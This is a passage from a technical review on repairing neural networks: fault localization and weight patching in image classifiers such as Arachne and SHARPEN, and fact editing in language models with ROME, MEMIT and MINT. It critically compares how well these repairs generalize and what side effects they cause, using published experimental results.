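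The size of the change also matters. GenMuNN and VERE, two cautious neuron-level methods, didn't lower accuracy on any classifier they could repair, which suggests that editing individual neurons isn't harmful in itself. But they fixed very little. GenMuNN's repair rate was zero on four of the five classifiers, and VERE's was 0.53% on the only one it could handle.

At the other extreme, I-REPAIR, which selects weights and then trains them, repaired 19.6% of failures on CIFAR-10, or about 2.7% of the test images, but broke 7.4% of the images. You et al. attribute its losses to aggressive adjustments. That explanation is about how far the weights moved, so it would apply equally to a method that changes the whole model.

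FSGMix and DeepRepair, two whole-model methods that make gentler changes, didn't differ significantly from Arachne in repair rate, but both did better on accuracy. DeepRepair also didn't differ significantly from Arachne in negative flip rate. Much of the whole-model advantage in repair rate therefore comes from the more drastic methods, two of which also produced four of the five ruined networks.

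A fairer test would keep the data and training method the same and vary only how much of the network may change. Qi, Wang and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment of this kind in *ArchRepair* (2023), using two datasets and three sizes of ResNet, a common image classifier. They used 100 test-set failures to find the neuron, layer or block (a group of layers) with the largest gradient, then trained either that part alone or the whole network on the ordinary training data. The table summarizes the changes in test accuracy, in percentage points, over the six combinations of network size and dataset.

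| Part of the network trained | Average change | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | +0.05 | −0.09 | +0.18 |
| One layer | +0.07 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| One block | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.19 |
| Whole network | +0.57 | −0.37 | +2.12 |

Training a single neuron barely changed accuracy, while training the whole network caused the largest drop. If changing one neuron disrupted how it works with the others, accuracy should have fallen here. One reason it didn't may be that the training data included many images the network already got right, so a disruptive change would have increased the training loss. This suggests that the drops in accuracy in the larger study came more from which inputs guided the repair and how far the weights moved than from changing only a few weights.

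Qi and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so a single-neuron change of +0.05 could mean that almost no predictions changed, or that the network corrected many images and broke nearly as many others. They also used the failures only to choose where to edit and didn't aim the training at them. The larger gains from training the whole network show that more adjustable weights can help when there is enough data, but this may not hold for a repairer with a few dozen failures of one type. None of these studies varied the share of the network that may change while holding the failures and the search fixed and counting both repairs and breaks.

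## Does it matter which weights are changed?

The choice of weights clearly affects how much a repair can do, but the tests so far don't show that the top-ranked weights are responsible for the failures. The natural test is to run the same search on the same failures three times, with the same budget and number of weights, using the top-ranked weights, randomly chosen ones and the bottom-ranked ones. If the ranking is worthless, all three runs should do about equally well. If only the top-ranked weights produce a repair, the ranking is useful, though those weights are not necessarily the source of the failures.

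### How Arachne ranks weights

Arachne's two measures are the size of the loss gradient and the weight's contribution to the output, known as its forward impact. For a weight $w_{ij}$ from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the forward impact is

$$f_{ij} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lj}} \cdot \frac{\partial O}{\partial o_j}$$

The fraction is the weight's share of everything that arrives at neuron $j$, and the second factor is how strongly the network's output $O$ responds to that neuron's output $o_j$.

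Sohn and colleagues compute both quantities on the failing inputs and on an equal number of randomly chosen correct inputs. They then divide one by the other:

$$G = \frac{|g_{\text{failing}}|}{1 + |g_{\text{correct}}|} \qquad F = \frac{f_{\text{failing}}}{1 + f_{\text{correct}}}$$

The 1 prevents division by zero. Arachne selects the Pareto front, the weights that no other weight beats on both $G$ and $F$.

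An invented example shows what these scores can miss. A network computes a "cat" score of $3h_1 + h_2$ and a "dog" score of $3.1h_1 + 0.3h_2$. Someone damages it by setting the weight on $h_2$ in the "cat" score to zero. The network now mistakes the first two cats below for dogs, and the repairer sees only the first mistake. Raising the damaged weight by just over 0.5, or the intact weight on $h_1$ in the "cat" score by just over 0.25, would correct that mistake.

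| Input | Activations | "Dog" score | "Cat" score after damage | Damaged weight raised | Intact weight raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing cat, given to the repair | (2, 1) | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5, fixed | 6.5, fixed |
| Unseen failing cat | (1, 3) | 4.0 | 3 | 4.5, fixed | 3.25, still wrong |
| Correct dog | (3, 0) | 9.3 | 9 | 9, still right | 9.75, broken |

As in the earlier example with three activations, the failing cat alone gives no hint of which patch will generalize.

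On the failing cat alone, the intact weight scores higher than the damaged one on both of Arachne's measures. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for a last-layer weight is the error in the predicted probability times the activation. The gradient is 1.24 for the intact weight and 0.62 for the damaged one because $h_1$ is twice as active as $h_2$. The intact weight also supplies the whole "cat" score, so its forward impact is 1 and the damaged weight's is 0.

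Dividing by the values for the correctly classified dog helps. $G$ becomes 0.55 for the intact weight and 0.62 for the damaged one, while $F$ is 0.5 for the intact weight and 0 for the damaged one. Neither weight scores higher on both measures, so both reach the Pareto front and the search can use the damaged one. This happens only because the network is barely right about the dog. If it had been confident, the gradients on the dog would have been close to zero, and the intact weight would have scored higher on both. Arachne picks its correctly classified inputs at random, and a well-trained network is confident about most of them.

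### Finding a weight damaged on purpose

Sohn and colleagues tested their ranking on networks they had deliberately damaged. In each trial, they picked a random weight from those with an above-average effect on the output, added random noise to it until at least 0.1% of the predictions on test images changed, and checked how high that weight ranked. They ran 30 trials for each network.

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve. With one damaged weight, this equals the share of the other weights that rank below it, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.5.

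| Network | Predictions changed by the damage | Arachne's score | Gradient alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61% | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17% | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
| Traffic signs | 4.94% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

Even with areas this close to 1, many intact weights can rank above the damaged one, because a network has so many weights. The Fashion-MNIST network has about 79,400, so an area of 0.9945 means that about 440 intact weights rank above the damaged one on average, although a few bad runs could account for most of that average. Arachne usually changes about eight weights in this network, so a high area doesn't show that the damaged weight would have been among them.

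The test also favours any method that finds influential weights, because the researchers only damaged weights with an above-average effect. If a fifth of the weights meet that condition, a method that ranks that fifth first, in random order, would score 0.9 without any information about the damage. The noise also had a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with most weights in networks like these. The damaged weight may have stood out because of its size, since forward impact grows with size. Sorting the weights from largest to smallest would have been an informative baseline.

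Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that in practice several weights contribute jointly to a misclassification. Their test shows that the score can roughly locate a fault inserted into one influential weight. It does not show whether ordinary failures have such a location.

### Arachne's weights against random ones

The comparison on ordinary failures is more informative. Using the random tenth of each classifier's failures described earlier, the researchers ran the same search with Arachne's weights, with the weights ranked highest by gradient alone, and with random weights, but without a bottom-ranked group. Arachne's Pareto front contained 11.6, 7.6 and 14.3 weights on average for the three classifiers, so the researchers used 12, 8 and 14 weights for the other two methods.

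The first column of results below is published, and the others follow from the published repair rates and net changes.

| Weights changed | Given failures repaired | Unseen failures repaired | Images fixed | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Arachne's score | 10.8% | 7.0% | 204 | 218 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient alone | 13.6% | 11.5% | 322 | 425 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 1.7% | 0.6% | 19 | 10 |
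| Fashion-MNIST, Arachne's score | 8.7% | 3.7% | 45 | 62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient alone | 9.5% | 4.2% | 50 | 70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 5.4% | 1.7% | 22 | 29 |
| Traffic signs, Arachne's score | 13.0% | 6.2% | 86 | 79 |
| Traffic signs, gradient alone | 10.7% | 6.4% | 85 | 93 |
| Traffic signs, random | 0.9% | 0.3% | 5 | 0 |

(The 218 differs slightly from the 225 given earlier, which came from a rounded break rate. The traffic-sign counts assume 1,250 failures, because the researchers say that a tenth was 125. Their stated accuracy implies only 327, but that doesn't fit the net changes they report.)

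On CIFAR-10, selecting weights by gradient alone repaired more failures than selecting them by Arachne's score, but it caused a net loss of 103 correct images, compared with 14 for Arachne's score. Sohn and colleagues suspect that this method selects weights with little forward impact, which the search then has to change drastically. This explanation fits the last layer poorly, because the effect of a change there doesn't depend on the weight's current value, so a weight that contributes little because it is small needs no larger change than any other. Selecting by gradient alone may instead have produced a set of weights that push the same scores in the same direction, which would both repair more failures and break more correct images.

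Changing random weights barely affected the predictions of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, so a ranking could beat random selection there just by finding weights that affect the predictions. Random selection did much better on the Fashion-MNIST network, which is smaller, with 100 hidden neurons where the others have 512 in their last hidden layer. Changing random weights in this network repaired 5.4% of the given failures, compared with 8.7% for the weights Arachne chose, and fixed about 0.78 images for each one it broke, compared with 0.72 for Arachne's. Arachne's ranking therefore changed this network's predictions more, but not more selectively.

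The ranking may still have helped the patches generalize. With random weights, the repair rate on unseen failures was only about a third of the rate on the given failures for all three networks. The ratio was 43% to 65% with Arachne's weights, and 44% to 85% with weights chosen by gradient alone. This is the experiment's best evidence that the choice of weights affects overfitting. However, the random weights could also have done worse because they have little influence on the network's output. A patch that barely changes any score can only correct images that were already close to the decision boundary, and the search will keep whichever tiny change happens to suit the images it was given.

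### Top, random and bottom neurons in SHARPEN

Sun and colleagues included a group of the lowest-ranked neurons when they tested SHARPEN, their 2026 repair tool, which ranks neurons by approximate Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is a player's share of the credit for a joint result, calculated by averaging what that player adds to the possible groups of other players. In SHARPEN, the players are neurons and the result is one of the network's outputs. Exact values would take far too much computation, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which compares activations with those on reference inputs and estimates all the contributions in one backward pass.

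The paper explains the ranking with a backdoor, which is a failure that an attacker plants by adding altered images to the training data. Afterwards a small mark on any image, called the trigger, makes the network predict the attacker's chosen class. SHARPEN takes an image with the trigger and estimates each neuron's contribution $S$ in two networks, the faulty one and the clean one from before the attack. The suspicion score of neuron $j$ is

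$$C(j) = |S_{\text{faulty}}(j) - S_{\text{clean}}(j)|$$

SHARPEN averages these differences over each layer to find the most suspicious layers, then selects the highest-scoring neurons within them. It uses a method called CMA-ES to search for new values for those neurons' weights.

Comparing the faulty network with a clean one makes localization much easier because it shows almost directly what the attack changed. Anyone who still had the clean network could also use it instead of repairing the faulty one. A classifier that confuses cats with dogs after ordinary training has no earlier version without the problem. Sun and colleagues describe their general method as comparing inputs that violate a requirement with benign inputs, but the backdoor example provides little evidence of how well localization works without a clean network.

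They compared the three groups on a backdoor, on images with tiny changes designed to fool the classifier, and on racial unfairness in a network that predicts income from census data. The table shows relative changes in the defect and in accuracy.

| Task | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Bottom-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | −99.12%, accuracy −0.60% | −0.51%, accuracy −1.53% | −0.05%, accuracy −0.14% |
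| Altered images | −95.00%, accuracy −0.66% | −0.48%, accuracy −0.66% | −0.66%, accuracy −0.06% |
| Racial unfairness | −90.80%, accuracy −2.37% | −36.36%, accuracy −1.54% | −16.67%, accuracy −3.05% |

The top-ranked neurons did far better on every task. In the backdoor experiment, the researchers used 1,000 test images for the repair and measured the attack's success on the rest, so the result also shows a kind of generalization. But those images carried the same planted trigger, so they were much more alike than ordinary failures.

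Sun and colleagues infer that the bottom-ranked neurons matter more for normal performance than for the defect. The two image tasks don't support this, because patches to those neurons changed accuracy by only 0.14% and 0.06%. The published results don't show whether the neurons had too little influence for any change to matter, or whether the search, whose objective weighs accuracy heavily, found changes that would have removed the defect but rejected them because they reduced accuracy too much.

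On the census task, patching random neurons removed over a third of the unfairness, and patching the bottom-ranked ones removed a sixth. This comparison is more useful because the patches in all three groups clearly had some effect. The top-ranked neurons still did better than random ones, but by a factor of 2.5, compared with nearly 200 in the other two tasks. The table gives a single figure for each group, so we can't tell how much another random draw would have changed the result.

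Two sets with the same number of neurons may also have different numbers of weights. In a convolutional layer, SHARPEN counts a whole filter as one neuron, and a filter can contain thousands of weights.

Sun and colleagues also replaced CMA-ES with another search method, RACOS, while keeping the same neurons. Unfairness fell by an average of 87.4% over five tasks, compared with 78.1% for CMA-ES. They take this as evidence that the repairs succeed largely because of accurate localization, but showing that would require a comparison with other neurons under RACOS. The search method also made a large difference on some tasks, such as gender in the census data, where changing it raised the reduction in unfairness from 57% to 97%.

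### Replacing one ranking with another

A different control keeps the search the same and replaces the ranking with a competing one. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) used it in *FairFLRep* to test a tool that repairs unfair classifiers. Their ranking starts from Arachne's gradient and forward impact but compares groups of people. A weight scores highly if it matters a lot for misclassified members of the disadvantaged group and less for misclassified members of the favoured group, after subtracting an amount based on the correctly classified inputs. For the control, they replaced this ranking with Arachne's and kept their own search, which minimizes a chosen measure of unfairness.

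Each version ran 30 times per network and unfairness measure, and a difference counted as a win only if it was statistically significant and not negligible. The 28 tabular comparisons cover seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, each tested on four unfairness measures.

| Task | Comparisons | New ranking fairer | No clear difference | Arachne's ranking fairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
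| Gender from faces, fairness by gender | 32 | 7 | 23 | 2 |
| Gender from faces, fairness by race or age | 24 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Tabular data, fairness by gender or race | 28 | 18 | 9 | 1 |

The new ranking rarely lost, but on face images it often made no difference. In the first row, all 16 comparisons on VGG16, the larger of the two image networks, were ties. In the second row, eight of the 11 wins were on the CelebA dataset, and all eight comparisons on FairFace were ties. The tabular results are stronger evidence that the ranking matters.

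The search's objective seems to have mattered more than how the weights were ranked. Openja and colleagues' tool differs from the original Arachne in both, and it was fairer than Arachne in 29 of the 32 comparisons in the first row and 23 of the 24 in the second. When only the ranking differed, it was fairer in 7 and 11. Most of the advantage on faces therefore came from making the reduction of unfairness an objective of the search. In NeuRecover, too, the scoring formula made more difference than the use of training history to choose weights.

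This control avoids the problem of inert random weights, since both rankings are designed to pick out influential ones. It can show that one ranking works better than the other, but not that either identifies the cause of the unfairness. The two versions may also have changed different numbers of weights, because the size of a Pareto front isn't fixed in advance.

### Matching the weights for influence

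A stronger control would compare the top-ranked weights with lower-ranked weights that affect the network's output just as much. I don't know of a repair study that has done this, but it wouldn't be difficult. Before the repair, the experimenter adds noise of a fixed size to the top-ranked weights and records how much the scores change on inputs that the network handles correctly and the repair won't use. The experimenter then draws sets of lower-ranked weights from the same layers until one has about the same effect under the same noise. The two sets should then differ only in their ranking.

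The experimenter should measure influence on correct inputs rather than failing ones. Arachne's gradient already measures influence on the failures, so a set matched to the top-ranked weights on that measure would consist largely of other highly ranked weights. It also makes sense to measure each set as a whole, because the effects of individual weights can add up or cancel out.

The repairer then gives each set of weights the same failures and the same search budget, and draws enough random matched sets to show how much they vary. The repairer can tune the search so that all the patches break the same share of correct inputs, then compare how many unseen failures they fix. Without this tuning, a set could look better only because its patch moved a class boundary further.

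Suppose that, at a break rate of 1%, changing the top-ranked weights repairs 40% of the unseen failures and changing random weights repairs 2%. If changing the matched weights repairs 38%, the ranking mostly identifies weights that can change the output. If changing them repairs only 5%, the top-ranked weights have a special effect on these failures. Even then, the failures may not originate in those weights, since changing a weight can compensate for a problem elsewhere in the network.

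## Do edits to a few weights of a language model generalize?

Edits to language models usually carry over to rewordings of the edited fact, but much less reliably to its consequences, and they often damage other facts about the same subject. This kind of repair, called model editing or knowledge editing, poses the same problem as repairing a classifier, but at a larger scale. Researchers change one answer by modifying a small part of the network, then check what else changed.

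*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of editing a model to name Steve Jobs instead of Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft. Researchers often insert false facts like this because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so a correct answer must come from the edit. The table shows one question for each kind of test, with the answer that would be right if the edit were true.

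| Test | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Rewording | Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Consequence | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College |
| Same subject, other fact | When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 |
| Other subject, same relation | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos |
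| Distracting prefix | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos |

### How ROME finds a layer and edits it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME is designed for standard language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small two-stage network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The last token's final hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token.

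Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes improbable.
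3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that state carried information about the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs had a much larger effect than attention at that token (6.6 points against 1.6), so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name.

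ROME writes the new fact into one of these MLPs. The MLP's first stage produces a list of activations $k$, which Meng and colleagues treat as a key. The second stage multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, and the result $Wk$ is the value that the key retrieves. To find the subject's key $k_*$, ROME averages the activations at the end of the name over 50 short random prefixes. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model predict the new answer, while keeping the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were. Finally, it changes the matrix so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$:

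$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. This change disturbs the values of the stored keys less, in squared error, than any other change that makes $k_*$ retrieve $v_*$.

This edit changes far more than a few weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the added rank-one matrix as a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so every weight in $W$ changes unless some of those numbers are zero. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, $W$ has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so one edit changes about 67 million weights, compared with about 11 for a typical Arachne patch. The search for $v_*$ can also adjust 4,096 numbers to fit a single fact, so success on that fact is about as weak as evidence of generalization as a perfect repair rate on seen failures.

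### Which other answers move

The formula also gives the effect on every other key $k$. The value it retrieves changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

This has the same form as the side effect of the last-layer patch for cats and dogs, except for $C^{-1}$, which discounts activations that are strong in most text. Suppose the edited subject's key is $(4, 1)$ and another subject's is $(4, 0)$. Without the discount, the other subject would receive 16/17 of the change, or 94%. If the first activation is typically about four times as large as the second in ordinary text, and the two vary independently around zero, the discount reduces this to 50%.

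The formula does not depend on the question being asked. These models process text from left to right, so the key at "Microsoft" is the same in "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is based in", and the edited MLP returns the same new value in both. Only later steps can distinguish the two prompts. We should therefore expect ROME to separate different subjects fairly well but different facts about the same subject badly.

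Meng and colleagues mostly tested the first of these. Their CounterFact dataset pairs each false fact with rewordings and with prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is correct. The first two columns below give the share of prompts on which GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the third gives the share on which the old answer stayed more probable. Both fine-tuning methods also changed only one layer.

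| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

ROME is the only method here that does well in all three columns. The fine-tuning results look like the trade-off that Arachne's $\alpha$ controlled in classifiers, because a large change affected the rewordings along with nearly everything else and a small one affected neither. ROME's near-perfect score on rewordings is less impressive because the rewordings keep the subject's name and so produce nearly the same key that ROME edited.

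Meng and colleagues also note that each edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

### Overfitting to the edited fact

Zhang and colleagues tested edited models on questions that weren't just rewordings of the edit. These are their results for single ROME edits to GPT-J, before and after the edit. The "target" is the newly inserted answer, such as "Steve Jobs", which is wrong for all of these questions.

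| Test | Probability of the target | Probability of the right answer | Right answer more probable than the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 0.3%, 41.0% | 5.2%, 18.0% | 94%, 35% |
| Same subject, other fact | 0.6%, 54.2% | 7.0%, 1.8% | 80%, 7% |
| Other subject, same relation | 0.3%, 2.5% | 9.4%, 8.4% | 84%, 80% |
| Distracting prefix | 4.6%, 26.1% | 17.1%, 12.6% | 65%, 33% |

After the edit, the model tends to answer "Steve Jobs" to almost any question about Microsoft, including when it was founded. Its answers about other companies' founders barely change. One would expect this pattern from ROME's key, and Zhang and colleagues also attribute it to the method's focus on the subject.

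The consequence row shows both overfitting and generalization. The probability of the right answer more than tripled, so the model made some use of the new fact, but the probability of repeating the target rose far more.

Several standard remedies for overfitting did little. Capping the weight changes reduced the overfitting, but the edit then failed on rewordings. Inserting many facts at once with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers, made little difference. Adding reworded versions of the new fact made results worse on every test except rewordings, probably because they taught the model to output the target however the question was phrased. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, did help.

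Zhang and colleagues' remedy trains $v_*$ so that the edited model processes the question much as the original model would if the new fact were in its prompt. This suppresses the wrong answer better than it restores the right one. With ROME on GPT-J, the remedy lowered the probability of the edit's target on consequence questions, where the target is the wrong answer, from 41.0% to 11.1%. Success on rewordings fell from 99.3% to 96.3%. But the probability of the right answer to consequence questions also fell slightly, from 18.0% to 17.2%. On other facts about the same subject, the right answer beat the target only 28% of the time, compared with 80% before any edit.

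### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger test of an edit's consequences. For instance, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, then Prince should become that man's brother, and "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" should include the new brother, because Prince founded the company. Prince's mother should stay the same. The researchers counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model got right before the edit, so the failures don't come from gaps in the model's knowledge or from failed edits.

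Average accuracy across the editing methods and models ranged from 38% to 66%. Even that is somewhat flattering, because the average includes the easy test of using another name for the same subject, on which accuracy was always at least 86.8%. For GPT-2, the harder tests gave these results:

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
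| Facts that reach the edit through another subject | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

(MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a more targeted one.)

The model had answered all the questions in the last row correctly before the edit, so an accuracy of 34% to 39% means that the edit broke 61% to 66% of those answers. That is close to the 64.7% that Huang and colleagues found. But ROME lowered GPT-2 XL's score on CounterFact's similar subjects by fewer than three points, so the same method would have seemed nearly harmless in an evaluation that tested only other subjects.

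Cohen and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-weight model, and by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. The comparison isn't exact, since each method was scored on the edits it made successfully. But it suggests that the models could often infer the consequences of a fact in the prompt, and that much of the failure comes from how the edit stores the fact.

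Most of the failures were also new errors. Of 200 incorrect responses from LLaMA after ROME edits, 20.5% gave the old answer, 45% were refusals to answer, and 34.5% were other wrong or unrelated answers.

### Does tracing point to the best layer?

ROME is based on the idea that one should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact separately at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the causal tracing effect at that layer. They measured success as the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

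At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME and MEMIT successfully edit many facts in layers 4 to 9 even though tracing placed those facts in other layers.

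These figures need some care because ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to predict. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The 94.7% probably mainly reflects the low score at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they measured success on rewordings and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another way of localizing facts, so high scores on one measure are unlikely to explain all of their findings.

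They also tried editing tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The clearest positive relationship was for making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that copies the setup of tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, edits generalize best in roughly the layers that tracing highlights. That average may be a reasonable guide to a default layer, but tracing did not help choose which layer to edit for an individual fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one of them can override what the others contribute.

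### Repairing code models one neuron at a time

MINT, which Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) present in *Neuron Patching*, is much closer to the localized repair of classifiers. It corrects one wrong token at a time in models that write code. MINT uses activations and gradients to rank the MLP neurons by how much they contributed to the wrong token. It then tries a patch on each of the top ten and keeps the one that most narrows the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right tokens. The patch shifts the neuron's weights in the direction that separates the right token from the wrong one. MINT can patch up to five neurons if one isn't enough, but on average it needed only one, which means changing a few thousand weights in these models.

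MINT reduced the share of wrong tokens on the prompts it was repairing by 30% to 78%, depending on the model and the kind of code. To test generalization, Gu and colleagues wrote 450 short prompts in 15 groups. In one group, for example, the model predicts "return" and the repair should make it predict "break". After a repair on one prompt, the other nine prompts in its group count as related, and prompts from the other 14 groups count as unrelated. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, where a large change is good on related prompts and bad on unrelated ones.

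| Model | MINT, related | MINT, unrelated | Random neurons, related |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 67.5 | 15.6 | 0.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 47.6 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 27.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

The test has a serious gap because it never checks whether the model still writes "return" where "return" is correct. On every related prompt, the model predicts "return" and the benchmark's expected answer is "break", while the unrelated prompts concern other tokens. A patch that raised "break" above "return" everywhere would therefore get a perfect score for generalization, and MINT's patches push the model in that direction. They may have only moved the boundary between the two tokens, as in the example of cats and dogs.

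The last column is more informative. There, MINT drew its candidate neurons at random instead of from the top of the ranking. Gu and colleagues report that these patches consistently corrected the given failure but hardly affected related prompts. In classifiers, changing random weights mostly failed to correct even the given failures, so this result is a better sign that the choice of neurons affects overfitting. It still doesn't show that the top-ranked neurons cause the errors, since they may simply be active on more prompts.

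Gu and colleagues also say that MINT can make several repairs in a row without significant side effects, and they support this with three cases from StarCoder2-3B. In the first, every repair succeeded and held. In the second, MINT corrected two of three wrong tokens. In the third, it corrected every wrong token, but the repaired model then got wrong a token it had previously got right, writing "path_to" for "path/to". Three chosen examples can't show how often repairs cause such errors.

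### More realistic tests

Most of these results come from tests that are easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to fix their answers to questions they had actually got wrong, so the task was a repair. They then scored the answers in two ways.

The usual method feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets "Horacio" wrong, the test supplies "Horacio" anyway and gives credit for "Coppola". It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so anything false that follows goes unnoticed. In the realistic version, the model reads an instruction before the question, continues from its own words and stops by itself, and another language model judges the answer. These are the results for ROME:

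| Model | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Reworded question, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| Mistral-7b | 84.5% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3-8b | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |

The paper's headline figure is lower, at 38.5%. It is an average over six methods on Llama-2, including GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%). These two add new components instead of changing existing weights, so ROME's figures are a better guide here.

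The edits succeeded on reworded questions 70% to 82% as often as on the edited questions. This drop is about as large as the one for Arachne's patches on CIFAR-10, even though a reworded question is much more like the original than one photograph of a cat is like another. ROME's choice of where to edit gave it no clear advantage. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, had a higher success rate than ROME on reworded questions for all three models, and on the edited questions for two.

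Yang and colleagues found little damage to unrelated answers after single edits. But they tested this with the zsRE dataset, and Meng and colleagues had warned that its unrelated questions are too remote from the edit to be a sensitive test. Repeatedly editing the same model gave much worse results, with an average success rate of only about 10% after 1,000 edits.

### Newer methods

Work from the past year addresses these failures separately. *FisherEdit* (2026) tries to limit the damage from repeated edits by penalizing changes to weights that matter for the model's other predictions. In its own tests, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Two competing methods, AlphaEdit and RECT, noticeably lowered the model's scores on coding and science tests. This is progress on preserving general ability, but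 ordinary text seldom mentions the edited subjects, so perplexity could stay flat even if the model starts getting other facts about them wrong.

Edits can still fail when the prompt is reworded. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that after several edits to the same subject, models complete the edited statement perfectly but fail badly when a question or instruction asks for the same fact. It proposes a fix called RoSE.

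Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, claim strong generalization across six editing tasks. Their method trains the model to reason with edited facts, then looks up the relevant ones whenever it answers. This is very different from repairing a few localized weights. It extends Cohen and colleagues' finding that models handle a new fact better when the prompt states it after "Imagine that".

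### What applies to small classifiers and controllers

Side effects depend on shared activations in both language models and classifiers, so damage from repairing a classifier should also be found among inputs whose activations resemble those of the repaired inputs. If a classifier mistakes cats for dogs, these inputs are correctly classified dogs whose activations resemble those of the repaired cats. They correspond to other facts about the edited subject in a language model. A random sample of correctly classified images contains few such dogs. Including them in the repair may also help, as adding facts about the same subject did in language models.

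The problem with the usual scoring method also applies to controllers. Feeding a language model the correct previous word is like testing a controller on recorded states that a good controller would have reached. In use, a controller has to continue from the results of its own mistakes. A classifier that labels one photograph at a time doesn't have this problem, because its outputs don't affect its later inputs.

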